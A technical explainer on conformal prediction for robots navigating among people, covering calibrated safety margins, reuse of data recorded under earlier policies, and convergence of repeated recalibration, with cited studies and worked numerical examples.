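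The closest evidence for crowds is about collisions rather than coverage. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained a robot by trial and error among 20 simulated ORCA pedestrians and then changed how the pedestrians behaved. The robot collided in 2.93% of runs in the original crowd, 5.71% when people walked in tight groups, and 12.75% when a fifth of them could move at twice the usual top speed. The rate was 1.04% when the pedestrians followed the social force model, which treats people as if physical forces pushed them apart.

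A wrong model of people can therefore make a robot either less safe or more cautious than necessary. Yao and colleagues' robot also kept adjusting its margins to recent errors, which protected it to some extent. A version with no margins collided in 7.33% of runs in the original crowd and in 25.81% with the fast walkers. A margin that comes only from a simulator doesn't adjust to errors in predicting real people, because the simulated people behave as programmed whatever real people do.

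### Margins that depend on the situation

Recalibrating for every plan lets the margin change with the situation. In one of Huang and colleagues' test cases, it was wider while the robot was in the middle of the crowd than before or after. This requires a batch of simulations at every planning step, which they found fast enough to run in real time on an ordinary graphics card. Another option is to run the simulations in advance and train a network to set the margin from the robot's observations.

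*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. Its planner uses a control barrier function h, which is positive when the robot is safe. Here h is the squared distance to a person minus the squared 1-metre safety radius. The robot may choose only commands that keep the sum of h and its rate of change at or above zero, so it must slow its approach as it gets closer. At 2 metres, h is 3. If the gap is closing at half a metre per second, h changes at a rate of −2, so the sum is 1 and the command is allowed.

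The robot calculates this sum from a forecast of the person's next action, so the result may be wrong. Gonzales and colleagues therefore require the sum to be at least λ instead of at least zero. λ is a margin on the safety condition, not a distance. With λ = 1.5, the robot in the example would have to slow down.

They choose λ by conformal risk control, which limits the average size of an error, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits how often errors occur. For each simulated moment, the loss is the amount by which the error in the sum exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. They pick the smallest λ that keeps the average loss, plus a correction for the limited sample, below α = 0.01. The average weights some moments more than others to allow for dependence over time.

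Gonzales and colleagues use Markov's inequality to get a probability of safety from an average. The inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. If the average excess is at most 0.01, the excess is above ε at most 0.01/ε of the time. For 99% assurance at each step, ε must be 1, and the theorem adds this to λ. In the example, that would use up all of the robot's slack even if λ were zero. The algorithm they list for running the robot applies the network's λ without adding ε.

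The network learned the margin from simulated runs, with inputs that included the robot's position, the predicted positions of people and the distance between them. Two sources of distribution shift affect this margin. First, the robot in these runs had no λ, so the simulated people reacted to a bolder robot than the one that would later use the margin. Second, the model of human behaviour for the crowd tests came from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. It takes the positions and speeds of everyone in the scene as input, so the simulated people can react to the robot, but only as pedestrians react to one another.

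In 500 simulated runs among pedestrians, the robot with the learned margin, which adapts to the situation, collided in 3.0% and reached its goal in 84.8%. With a fixed margin (constant λ), it collided in 10.2% and reached its goal in only 31.6%, and with no allowance for forecast error it collided in 38.8%. The authors acknowledge that the learned margin fell slightly short of the 99% target, which they attribute to the network's imperfect estimates, and that a distribution shift during use would make this worse. Even if the margin held 99% of the time at each step, 55% of runs in their simpler 80-step head-on test would contain at least one failure, assuming failures were independent.

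A margin can also adapt to the situation by changing shape. People are often harder to forecast along their direction of walking than across it, so a circle wide enough for the larger errors blocks unnecessary space on both sides of the person. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circle with an ellipse fitted to each person's earlier forecast errors. If those errors are typically 0.6 metres along the path and 0.2 metres across it, the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide and has a third of the area of the smallest circle that contains it.

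Li and colleagues tested the ellipses in simulated crowds that moved differently from the training crowd. Coverage was 2.62 to 6.07 percentage points higher than with adaptive circles, and the margins took up 60% less area. Collision rates were 5.44 to 6.64 points lower than with earlier methods, but the robot's training put extra weight on the worst episodes, so the ellipses may not be the only reason for the drop.

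In principle, the forecaster could take the robot's plan as an input and predict how others will react to it. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, considered this too slow to combine with a planner that searches over many plans. His planner for simulated traffic widens the margin only around vehicles whose motion no longer resembles the forecaster's training data. Margins around other vehicles stay narrow, but the robot gives a vehicle more room only after it starts behaving unusually.

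### Trials among people

Huang and colleagues have not yet tested their planner among real people and list this as future work. Other teams have run robots with related margins in real crowds. Yao and colleagues ran their simulation-trained robot outdoors in sparse and dense crowds without retraining it, and reported that it moved safely. Li and colleagues also ran their software on a physical robot without further training. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) deployed a four-legged robot that adjusts its margins online. These trials show that the software can run on a real robot with real sensors, but the teams compared methods using figures from simulation, so the trials tell us little about how far a simulated margin falls short with real people.

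A direct test of coverage would not need many episodes. A planner that simulates reactions at every step is a fixed policy, because it always turns a scene into a plan by the same rule even though the margin varies. An engineer can therefore measure its coverage on real episodes recorded while it runs. If 29 independent episodes in a row stay within the margins, the engineer can be 95% confident that coverage is above 90%, because at 90% coverage such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time.

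## Reusing data collected under an earlier policy

A company that has run delivery robots for a year has thousands of episodes with real pedestrians, but it recorded them all under a policy it may now want to change. The old robots will sometimes have done what the new policy would do, and those episodes are evidence about the new policy. Weighted conformal prediction uses this evidence by weighting each old score by the probability of its episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, trace the method to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues.

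### Weighting the scores

Suppose a car meets one pedestrian per episode and randomly chooses at the start whether to go first or wait. It goes first 20% of the time under the old policy and 60% under the new one. An old episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 if the car went first and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 if it waited.

Among 99 calibration episodes, the car went first in 20 and waited in 79. Pedestrians are harder to forecast when the car goes first, so those 20 scores run from 0.62 to 1.00 metres in steps of 0.02, and the waiting scores are all below 0.62. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new episode. The margin is the score at which the sum reaches that level. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

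The 20 old episodes in which the car went first have a weight of 3 each, and the 79 in which it waited have a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 99.5. If the car goes first in the new episode, the total rises to 102.5, and 90% of that is 92.25. The waiting scores contribute 39.5, and the 18 smallest going-first scores bring the sum to 93.5, so the margin is the largest of those 18, 0.96 metres. If the car waits, 17 going-first scores are enough and the margin is 0.94 metres. Without weights, the margin would be the 90th smallest of all the scores, 0.82 metres, which would cover only about 73% of episodes under the new policy.

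To see why this works, suppose we have the 99 old episodes and the new one but don't know which came last. If one policy produced all 100, each is equally likely to be the last. With two policies, the chance that a given episode was the last is proportional to the probability that the new policy produced it and the old policy produced the other 99. The probability that the old policy produced all 100 doesn't depend on which came last, so dividing by it leaves the given episode's weight. The new score therefore falls within the margin with at least 90% probability.

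### Why other people's behaviour cancels

The weight seems to require the probability of a whole episode, which depends on how pedestrians behave. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the positions of everyone at each time step, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the robot's actions. Under a policy π, the probability of an episode is

p(x₁) × π(a₁|x₁) × p(x₂|x₁,a₁) × π(a₂|x₂) × p(x₃|x₂,a₂) × …

The first factor describes who turns up and where they stand. Each π(a|x) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation x. The remaining factors describe what happens next, including how people respond, and nobody knows them. But if people respond in the same way to the same situation and action, these factors are identical under both policies and cancel when the engineer divides:

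w = π_new(a₁|x₁)/π_old(a₁|x₁) × π_new(a₂|x₂)/π_old(a₂|x₂) × …

The pedestrians' response probabilities cancel, leaving only the robot's action probabilities. This holds even if the pedestrians react strongly or react to everything that has happened so far in the episode.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) derives this ratio for robots and vehicles that react to each other. It also shows why the recording must include the robot's actions as well as everyone's positions. Several actions can lead to the same positions, so an engineer with positions alone would have to average over the possible actions, and the unknown factors inside those averages would no longer cancel.

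### What the cancellation requires

Data collected under an earlier policy can be reused only if people respond to what the robot does in the episode and not to the policy's reputation. Suppose commuters are used to a car that always yields. If a new policy yields less often, they will at first step out as before and then learn to wait, so p(x₂|x₁,a₁) changes even though the car's visible motion at that moment is the same. Old recordings don't show this change. The assumption is most plausible where pedestrians rarely meet the same robot twice, or in the first days after a policy change.

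Binny and Dixit correctly object that Kuipers and colleagues' approach does not let the other agents' policies change, but agents can change what they do without changing their policies. In Binny and Dixit's problem statement, the other agents use a planner with a margin of zero, which is a fixed rule for responding to whatever the robot does, so the unknown factors would cancel. Weighting would still fail, but because the robot's planner is deterministic.

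A deterministic planner always takes the same path from the same situation. Suppose the old planner uses a margin of 0.5 metres and the new one uses 0.7, which leads them to take different paths. The new planner would never have driven the old path, so the old episode gets a weight of zero. The new episode gets an infinite weight because the old planner would never have driven the new path, and this makes the calculated margin infinite too. Old episodes count only if both planners would have driven identically, and in those episodes the margin made no difference. The old policy therefore has to be random, with some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. Kuipers and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the robot's actions to ensure this.

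The engineer also has to know the probabilities of the robot's actions. A neural network that outputs a probability for each action provides them directly, as long as the log includes everything the network took as input, but an optimiser that returns a single path doesn't. Estimating the weights can reduce coverage. Kuipers and colleagues cite a result that limits the loss to half the weight's absolute error, averaged over episodes from the old policy. An engineer without usable probabilities can instead widen the margin by a bound on how far scores can shift.

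### Long episodes

The weight is a product with one factor per time step, so it can become very large. Suppose the new planner is deterministic and the old policy matches its action with probability 5/6 at every step. Each matching step then contributes a factor of 1/(5/6) = 1.2, so an episode that matches at all 50 steps gets a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. About one old episode in 9,100 does this, and the rest get a weight of zero.

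Nearly all of the old policy's data are useless, even though it agreed with the new policy five times out of six. With 1,000 recorded episodes, there is a 90% chance that none matches the new policy. A finite 90% margin requires nine matching episodes, which means recording about 82,000.

The problem is milder if both policies are random. Suppose both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the speed command at every step, and their commands differ by Δ before the noise is added. After T steps, N old episodes are worth roughly N/exp(TΔ²/σ²) episodes from the new policy. For 50 steps, a difference of 0.1 metres per second and noise of 0.5, the divisor is e², so 1,000 old episodes are worth about 135 new ones. If the noise is 0.2 metres per second, the divisor is e^12.5, or about 270,000, and the same 1,000 episodes are worth less than one. People would easily notice noise of 0.5 metres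 per second in a robot that moves at walking pace, and they might well react to it.

The weight contains one ratio for each random choice, not for each time step. A robot could draw its margin at random before each episode, with known probabilities, and keep it until it reaches the goal. With a deterministic planner, the weight is then a single ratio. For instance, if the old policy picked each of six margins equally often and the new one always uses 0.7 metres, episodes driven with 0.7 get a weight of 6 and the rest get zero. This is equivalent to calibrating only on the sixth of the data that used 0.7 metres, so it estimates T(0.7) directly. If the new policy also varies its margin, more of the old episodes contribute.

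### A test with several agents

MA-COPP, a method from Kuipers and colleagues, forecasts the next few steps for all agents at once and scores each episode by a weighted maximum error, as Cleaveland and colleagues did. The robot follows its old policy until the forecast and then switches to the new one. The ratio therefore covers only the forecast steps, which keeps it small, but the guarantee covers only the first forecast after a switch. Once the new policy has been running for a while, the robot reaches situations with different frequencies than before, so the ratio would also have to include the steps before the forecast.

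The new episode's weight depends on what the robot and the others will do, which the forecaster doesn't yet know. In principle, the forecaster would have to test every possible future separately, each with its own weight. With three agents, two coordinates and 12 steps, a future has 72 dimensions, far too many for a grid. Kuipers and colleagues instead use the largest weight among the futures that pass the test. Because a larger weight for the new episode can only widen the margin, the margin computed from this weight is wide enough for all of those futures.

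To find that largest weight, they learn a model of the other agents from the old data and sample futures from it. The search may miss the largest weight and make the margin too small, so the implemented version has no exact guarantee. The weight can also be so large that the margin is infinite. With a 95% target, this happens when the new episode's weight is more than 1/19 of the sum of the old weights.

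In their first experiment, three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and one of them changed its policy. The old policy replaced the agent's preferred move with a random one 10% of the time. The new policy also chose "down", regardless of the situation, in 10% to 30% of steps. At 30%, "down" becomes about 13 times as likely when it isn't the agent's preferred move, and four such moves in a 12-step forecast can give a weight above 1,000.

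Coverage with unweighted margins fell up to 20 percentage points short of the 95% target. MA-COPP met the target until the share of forced moves reached 20%, then fell slightly below it. Kuipers and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the search missing the largest weight. MA-COPP also gave infinite margins for up to 6.6% of test cases.

The second experiment was a simulated race between three small cars. The test car's old policy took a random action 20% of the time, and its new policies did so 30% to 70% of the time. The table compares margins calibrated on data from the old policy, with and without weights, against margins calibrated on data from the new policy. An engineer would not have that second set of data in practice.

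| Random actions under the new policy | Old data, unweighted | Old data, MA-COPP | Data from the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |

The shift had little effect here. Even at 70%, the unweighted margin covered only about one point less than a margin calibrated on the new policy's data, and MA-COPP's margin was about 6% wider than that one. The forecasts reached only four steps ahead. Kuipers and colleagues report that larger shifts can make the ratio grow very large and the guarantee trivial, but they left those results out for lack of space.

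Neither experiment isolates the effect of other agents' reactions. The score includes errors in forecasting the robot, whose policy has just changed, so part of the lost coverage comes from the robot's own motion. A planner has the robot's path and needs a margin only around the other agents. In the race, the two opponents also followed set lines around the track, which left them little room to react. The experiments do show that the weights can correct a shift over short horizons, whatever its source.

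### When the calibration data choose the policy

So far, the new policy has been fixed before anyone looked at the calibration scores. A robot that plans with its calibrated margin breaks this condition. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this *feedback covariate shift* in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The calibration data influence which inputs (covariates) come next, here the situation and the robot's actions, but the response to any given input stays the same. They mainly study protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones, but they also list autonomous driving as an example.

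The bag argument still works if each episode's weight has its own numerator. The bag holds 100 episodes, the 99 used for calibration and the new one. The chance that a particular episode came last depends on which policy the engineer would have chosen after calibrating on the other 99, so the numerator is the episode's probability under that policy. This means comparing 100 policies and repeating the calculation for every possible outcome of the new episode.

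The correction is small if one episode has little influence on the policy. Replacing one of 99 scores moves the 90th smallest by at most one rank, so the 100 margins would usually be close together. But with a deterministic planner, even a slightly different margin can produce a path that has zero probability under the old policy.

Splitting the data avoids calculating weights that account for the policy's dependence on the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that if one set of data determines the policy and a separate set calibrates it, the policy is independent of the calibration set and the ordinary weights are valid. An engineer could choose a planning margin r from the first half of the episodes, then use the weighted second half to check that the required margin is no larger than r. If it is larger, trying another r and checking it on the same half makes the policy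 depend on the calibration data again.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested weighted prediction regions in simulated protein design, aiming to cover 90% of outcomes. For one fluorescence measure, the regions covered at most 92.4%, so they were hardly wider than necessary. The regions grew wider as the design method moved more aggressively away from known proteins. In a second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, the most aggressive setting gave infinite regions for more than 17% of designs.

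When a robot recalibrates repeatedly, each policy depends on the data from all earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues proved in 2024 that weighted conformal prediction gives valid coverage for such data, and for any other joint distribution with a probability density, if the engineer can compute how likely the data would be in every possible order. But n + 1 data points have (n+1)! orders, far too many to check even for n = 32. If the only thing that changes is how the system picks its next input, most orders have equal probability, but the amount of computation still multiplies with each step.

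They therefore kept only the factors from the last few steps. With 32 initial points and five steps, the full calculation takes on the order of 52 million terms (33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37), while keeping two steps takes 1,332 (36 × 37). In simulated protein design over five steps, this approximation maintained its target coverage, though some of its intervals were infinite. The unweighted method and Fannjiang and colleagues' one-step weights fell below the target. A version that calibrates on separate data, with three steps kept, maintained its target coverage over 70 rounds of choosing which data points to label.

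These methods return a margin that is valid for a given policy, but the planner needs a policy whose own margin is large enough.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a trusted one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calibrate the policy itself. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and an optimised policy π₁, which performs better but is untested. The risk is the average of a loss between 0 and a maximum B. For example, the loss could be 1 when the robot comes within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. They form a range of compromises between the two policies by limiting the ratio π₁(a|x)/π₀(a|x) to different values of β. Each compromise policy gives an action a probability proportional to the smaller of π₁(a|x) and β × π₀(a|x).

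Suppose the car goes first 10% of the time under the safe policy and 70% of the time under the optimised one. For β = 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for going first and 0.3 for waiting, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives 25% and 75%. For β = 2, the car goes first 40% of the time. It follows the optimised policy when β is 7 or more and the safe policy when β is a third or less.

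If the car comes too close in 30% of episodes when it goes first and in 1% when it waits, the safe policy has a risk of 3.9% and the optimised policy has a risk of 21.3%. To keep the risk within a tolerance α of 10%, the car may go first at most 31% of the time, which corresponds to β = 1.35. The engineer doesn't know the 30% and 1% rates, but can estimate the risk of each compromise between the two policies by weighting the episodes recorded under the safe policy.

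The algorithm starts with the smallest β and increases it step by step. At each step it adds the weighted losses to a penalty for the new episode, which it assumes to have the maximum loss and the largest possible weight. It stops as soon as the sum exceeds α and returns the previous β. Estimating the risk of every compromise and then picking the boldest that looks safe would be biased towards those whose risk happens to be underestimated in the data.

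The theorem guarantees that the average loss is at most α + max(α, B−α) × ε, where ε measures how sensitive the choice of β is, as the average relative change in β when one data point is swapped for another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.118. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average rather than for each individual situation. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation, so the algorithm treats all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

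In one experiment, a learner repeatedly chose which data points to add to its training set, and some choices violated a constraint. The method kept violations at the 20% target on all three datasets while prediction error fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences designed to mimic the difficulty of biological ones. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept that share near the chosen tolerance and found slightly better sequences at tolerances above 60%, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

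A tolerance of 60% makes sense for a computer search but not for a robot near people. In these experiments, the assumption that responses stay the same also held by construction, because whether a sequence is feasible does not depend on the policy that proposes it.

### Applying it to a robot among people

An advantage for robots would be that the loss can be defined directly as coming too close to a person. The recorded losses already include people's reactions, so the engineer would not need to calibrate forecast errors and then work out how the margin changes them.

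The method uses the probability of an action given a situation, but a robot in a crowd makes many decisions while people move. To draw from the compromise policy, the software proposes an action from one policy and accepts or rejects it. It can't do this for a whole episode in advance, because later actions depend on what people do in between. If each short plan is treated as a separate action, the robot's earlier plans affect the situations it meets later, while the theorem assumes that the distribution of situations is stable. Drawing one margin per episode avoids both problems. The situation is then the scene at the start, the action is the margin, and β limits how much more often the robot may use small margins than the safe policy did.

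The safe policy must still use those small margins occasionally, or their weights are undefined. This means accepting a few episodes in which the robot drives closer to people than usual, while keeping the average risk over all episodes within the tolerance. If the safe policy picks 0.5 metres in 1% of episodes and the optimised policy picks it in half of them, the ratio of these frequencies is 50, and the algorithm allows a ratio that large only if there are many calibration episodes.

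The penalty for the new episode determines how many calibration episodes, N, are needed. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the largest weight is 5 and the average weight is 1. If the robot never came too close in the calibration data, the requirement is 5/(N+5) ≤ 0.01, so N must be at least 495. If the weighted rate of close encounters is 0.5%, N must be at least 990. A tolerance of one in 10,000, closer to what a city might accept for collisions, requires about 50,000 episodes without a collision. Regular pedestrians would have time to learn how the robot behaves over that many episodes, but the recordings would have to come from a period in which their responses stayed the same.

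## Recalibrating until margin and behaviour agree

Weighting old recordings tells an engineer little about a deterministic planner with a new margin. The engineer can instead drive with the new margin and see how people react. Repeated recalibration does this in *rounds*, batches of episodes that the car drives under one policy:

1. Choose a starting margin, such as zero.
2. Drive a round of episodes with that margin.
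3. Calculate a new margin from the round's scores in the ordinary way.
4. Drive the next round with the new margin, and continue until the margin stops changing.

Each round estimates T(r), the margin required when the car plans with margin r, and the next round uses that estimate as its margin. The margin stops changing only at a *fixed point*, where T(r) = r. The car then plans with the margin that its own driving requires, and the calibration data come from the policy it will keep using.

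Huang and colleagues' planner runs a similar loop inside a simulator, but here the people are real, so every round exposes them to a margin that may be wrong. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed the same loop for any forecasting model that is repeatedly retrained on data its previous version influenced.

### Rounds that settle and rounds that don't

The table shows the margin in metres in each round for three possible forms of T. All three have their fixed point at 0.8 metres.

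| Round | T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r | T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r | T(r) = 1.76 − 1.2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

The margin is too small in every round with T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r, and it alternates between too small and too large with T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r. In both cases, its distance from 0.8 metres halves each round.

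With T(r) = 1.76 − 1.2r, the car's margin starts only 10 centimetres above the fixed point, but the next three rounds put it 12 centimetres below, 14 above and 17 below. People's reactions are limited, so the swings would eventually stop growing and the car would alternate between a wide margin and a narrow one.

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope of T. The rounds therefore converge to it if the slope is between −1 and 1, and move away if the slope is steeper.

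The starting margin also matters. With T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r, a car that starts at 2 metres moves to 1.4, 1.1 and then 0.95 metres, each more than it needs. The margin converges to the same 0.8 metres, but it is never too small along the way.

A fixed point is also not necessary for safety, because any margin with T(r) ≤ r is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable solution. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A planner that changes sides once its margin reaches a certain size could cause a similar jump. Suppose T(r) is 0.9 metres for margins below 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres for all others. The rounds then use 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and never settle, although every margin from 0.6 metres upwards is large enough. After round 2 the engineer knows that a car with a margin of 0.9 metres needs only 0.3, and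 can stop recalibrating and keep the 0.9.

### Averaging the old margin and the new one

An engineer can damp the swings by moving only part of the way to the new margin. With weight γ on the new margin T(r), the next round uses (1−γ)r + γT(r). For T(r) = 1.76 − 1.2r and equal weights, a margin that starts at 0.9 metres goes to 0.79 and then 0.801, so it quickly settles near 0.8 instead of diverging as it did with full updates.

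If T has slope s, the averaged rule has slope 1 − γ + γs. For s = −1.2 and γ = 0.5, this is −0.1. For any negative s, a small enough γ brings the slope between −1 and 1. If s is above 1, the averaged slope is also above 1, whatever the weight. Suppose T(r) = 0.4 + 1.2r, perhaps because people take more advantage of a car that gives them more room. Without averaging, successive rounds use margins of 0, 0.4, 0.88 and 1.46 metres. Averaging with equal weights slows the growth to 0, 0.2, 0.42 and 0.66 metres but doesn't stop it. No margin is large enough in this example, so the engineer has to change the planner or the forecaster.

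Averaging also slows convergence when the margins would have settled without it. With T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r and equal weights, the margins are 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.46 metres, so the car drives near people with too small a margin for longer.

Other versions of the idea slow the retraining. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes *regularised* retraining, which adds a term that prevents large jumps between rounds. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) averaged the data from the last two rounds instead of the models. They proved that retraining then converges for a combined sensitivity of up to about 1.155, whereas using only the latest data requires it to be below 1, a gain they call modest. Their condition limits only the size of the response, whereas an engineer who knows that T falls can choose γ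 to suit.

Starting with a wide margin and averaging work well together. With T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r, a start at 1.2 metres and equal weights, the successive margins are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.825 metres. The car needs 0.6, 0.75 and 0.79 metres, so the margin is large enough each time. Ensuring this requires knowing roughly how steep T is. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also start from a safe threshold and lower it with an allowance for the shift, which keeps the risk within its tolerance in every round.

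### Stable and optimal solutions

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data then returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

In their example, a coin's chance of heads after a forecast f is 0.6 + 0.2f. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the chance of heads is then also 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 has a lower average squared error of 0.183, although the chance of heads is then only 0.77. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the mistake raises it.

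For a robot, the nearest equivalent of an optimal solution is the margin that gives the quickest trips among those that are large enough. Recalibration may settle on a different margin. Suppose T(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r for margins up to 0.8 metres. Above that, people start to rely on the car giving way, and T climbs by 2 centimetres per centimetre until it levels off at 1.5 metres. T has three fixed points, at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 metres. A car that starts with no margin settles at 0.6 metres. A car that starts at 2 metres goes to 1.5 and stays there, because its own caution produces the erratic crossings that make 1.5 metres necessary. The coverage is correct in both cases, but a drawback of starting wide is that the second car keeps two and a half times the distance of the first.

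The slope is 2 at the fixed point of 0.9 metres. A car that starts at 0.91 metres drifts up to 1.5, one that starts at 0.89 drifts down to 0.6, and averaging can't keep either of them near 0.9.

Stable solutions can be very poor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

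### Binny and Dixit's theorem

Binny and Dixit applied this theory to a robot's margin. In their theorem, they measure how far a distribution has moved by the 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every score rises by 5 centimetres, the distance is 5 centimetres.

The analysis assumes that the planner, which uses model predictive control (MPC), and the calibration step both have limited sensitivity. If two margins differ by 10 centimetres, the distributions of paths they lead to are at most L_MPC × 10 centimetres apart. If two distributions are 10 centimetres apart, calibration gives margins at most L_CP × 10 centimetres apart. Changing the margin r by 1 centimetre therefore changes the recalibrated margin T(r) by at most L_MPC × L_CP centimetres.

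If this product is below 1, each round brings any two margins closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one fixed point, which the rounds approach from any start. With a product of 0.8, the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fifth per round. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem has the same structure, and they showed that retraining can fail to converge once the combined sensitivity reaches 1.

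The assumption about calibration is doubtful. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions, citing *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025). Aolaritei and colleagues measure shifts differently, allowing every outcome to move by up to a distance ε and a fraction ρ of the probability to move any distance. *When Environments Shift* explains that an engineer who allows for such a shift has to increase the margin by an amount that depends on ε and read it off at a coverage level that is higher by ρ. If only the small movements occur and the score changes no faster than the path, the margin changes by at most ε, which gives a constant of 1. The change in the margin due to ρ has no such limit.

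The earth mover's distance allows both kinds of movement. Suppose 91% of episodes have a score of 0.5 metres and 9% have a score of 2 metres, so the 90% margin is 0.5 metres. A new policy makes another 2% of pedestrians hesitate, which raises their scores from 0.5 to 2 metres. The distributions are 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 metres apart, but now 11% of scores are at 2 metres, so the 90% margin rises to 2 metres. That increase of 1.5 metres is 50 times the distance between the distributions.

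Smoother scores give only limited help. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the change in coverage by √(2LW), where W is the earth mover's distance and L is the highest density of the old scores. For scores spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70 metres, L is 10 per metre. If every score rises by half a centimetre, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 32 percentage points, but it actually falls by 5. Because of the square root, making the shift a quarter as large only halves the bound.

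Using a stricter measure, the greatest distance that any probability has to move, would make L_CP equal to 1, but the assumption about the planner would then fail. Binny and Dixit justify that assumption for planners whose solution changes smoothly with the margin. However, even a tiny increase in the keep-out circle around a pedestrian can make the car switch from passing on the left to passing on the right. Such a switch affects few episodes, so it barely alters the average distance, but it moves the paths in those episodes by metres.

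The engineer can estimate the slope of T directly, without using either distance. If rounds at 0.5 and 0.7 metres give required margins of 0.9 and 0.8, the slope between them is about −0.5, which is well within the range where the rounds settle. This is evidence only about those two margins, whereas the theorem covers every possible start.

### Before the margin has settled

The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that it guarantees convergence to a fixed point but not coverage after each update. A car that follows the procedure may therefore have too small a margin for several rounds.

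Binny and Dixit's algorithm also averages old and new margins, which the theorem doesn't cover. This does no harm, because if the slope of T is between −1 and 1, the slope after averaging is too. But averaging makes it harder to know when to stop. The algorithm stops when the margin changes by less than a set amount between rounds. If the new margin has a weight of only 0.2, a change of 10 centimetres means the margin in use is still 50 centimetres from the required one.

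Pedestrians who adapt slowly cause a similar problem. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice always produces the same distribution of data. If pedestrians adapt only halfway to the car's new behaviour during a round, the calibrated margin also moves only halfway, as if the engineer had averaged the old and new margins with equal weights. Small changes in the margin between rounds can then mean that pedestrians are still adapting.

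With limited data, the rounds settle only approximately. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples ends up near the stable point, but the number of samples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. For a path of 20 positions, which has 40 dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Calibration needs far fewer samples because it reduces each episode to one score.

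Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, note that Binny and Dixit don't analyse how much data their method needs, and provide such an analysis for conformal prediction in general. They measure feedback by a constant L, where the total variation distance between two forecasters' data distributions is at most L times the difference between the forecasters. If L is below 1, the data needed for a given accuracy grow by a factor of about 1/(1−L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

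If each round underestimates T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r by 1 centimetre, the margin settles at 0.78 metres, 2 centimetres too low. With a slope of 0.9, the same error leaves the margin 10 centimetres too low. To bring that down to 1 centimetre, the engineer has to estimate T ten times as accurately, which takes a hundred times the data. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, keeping the excess miscoverage below 2 percentage points took about 107/(1−L)² + 97 samples, or roughly 500 for L = 0.5 and 1,300 for L = 0.7.

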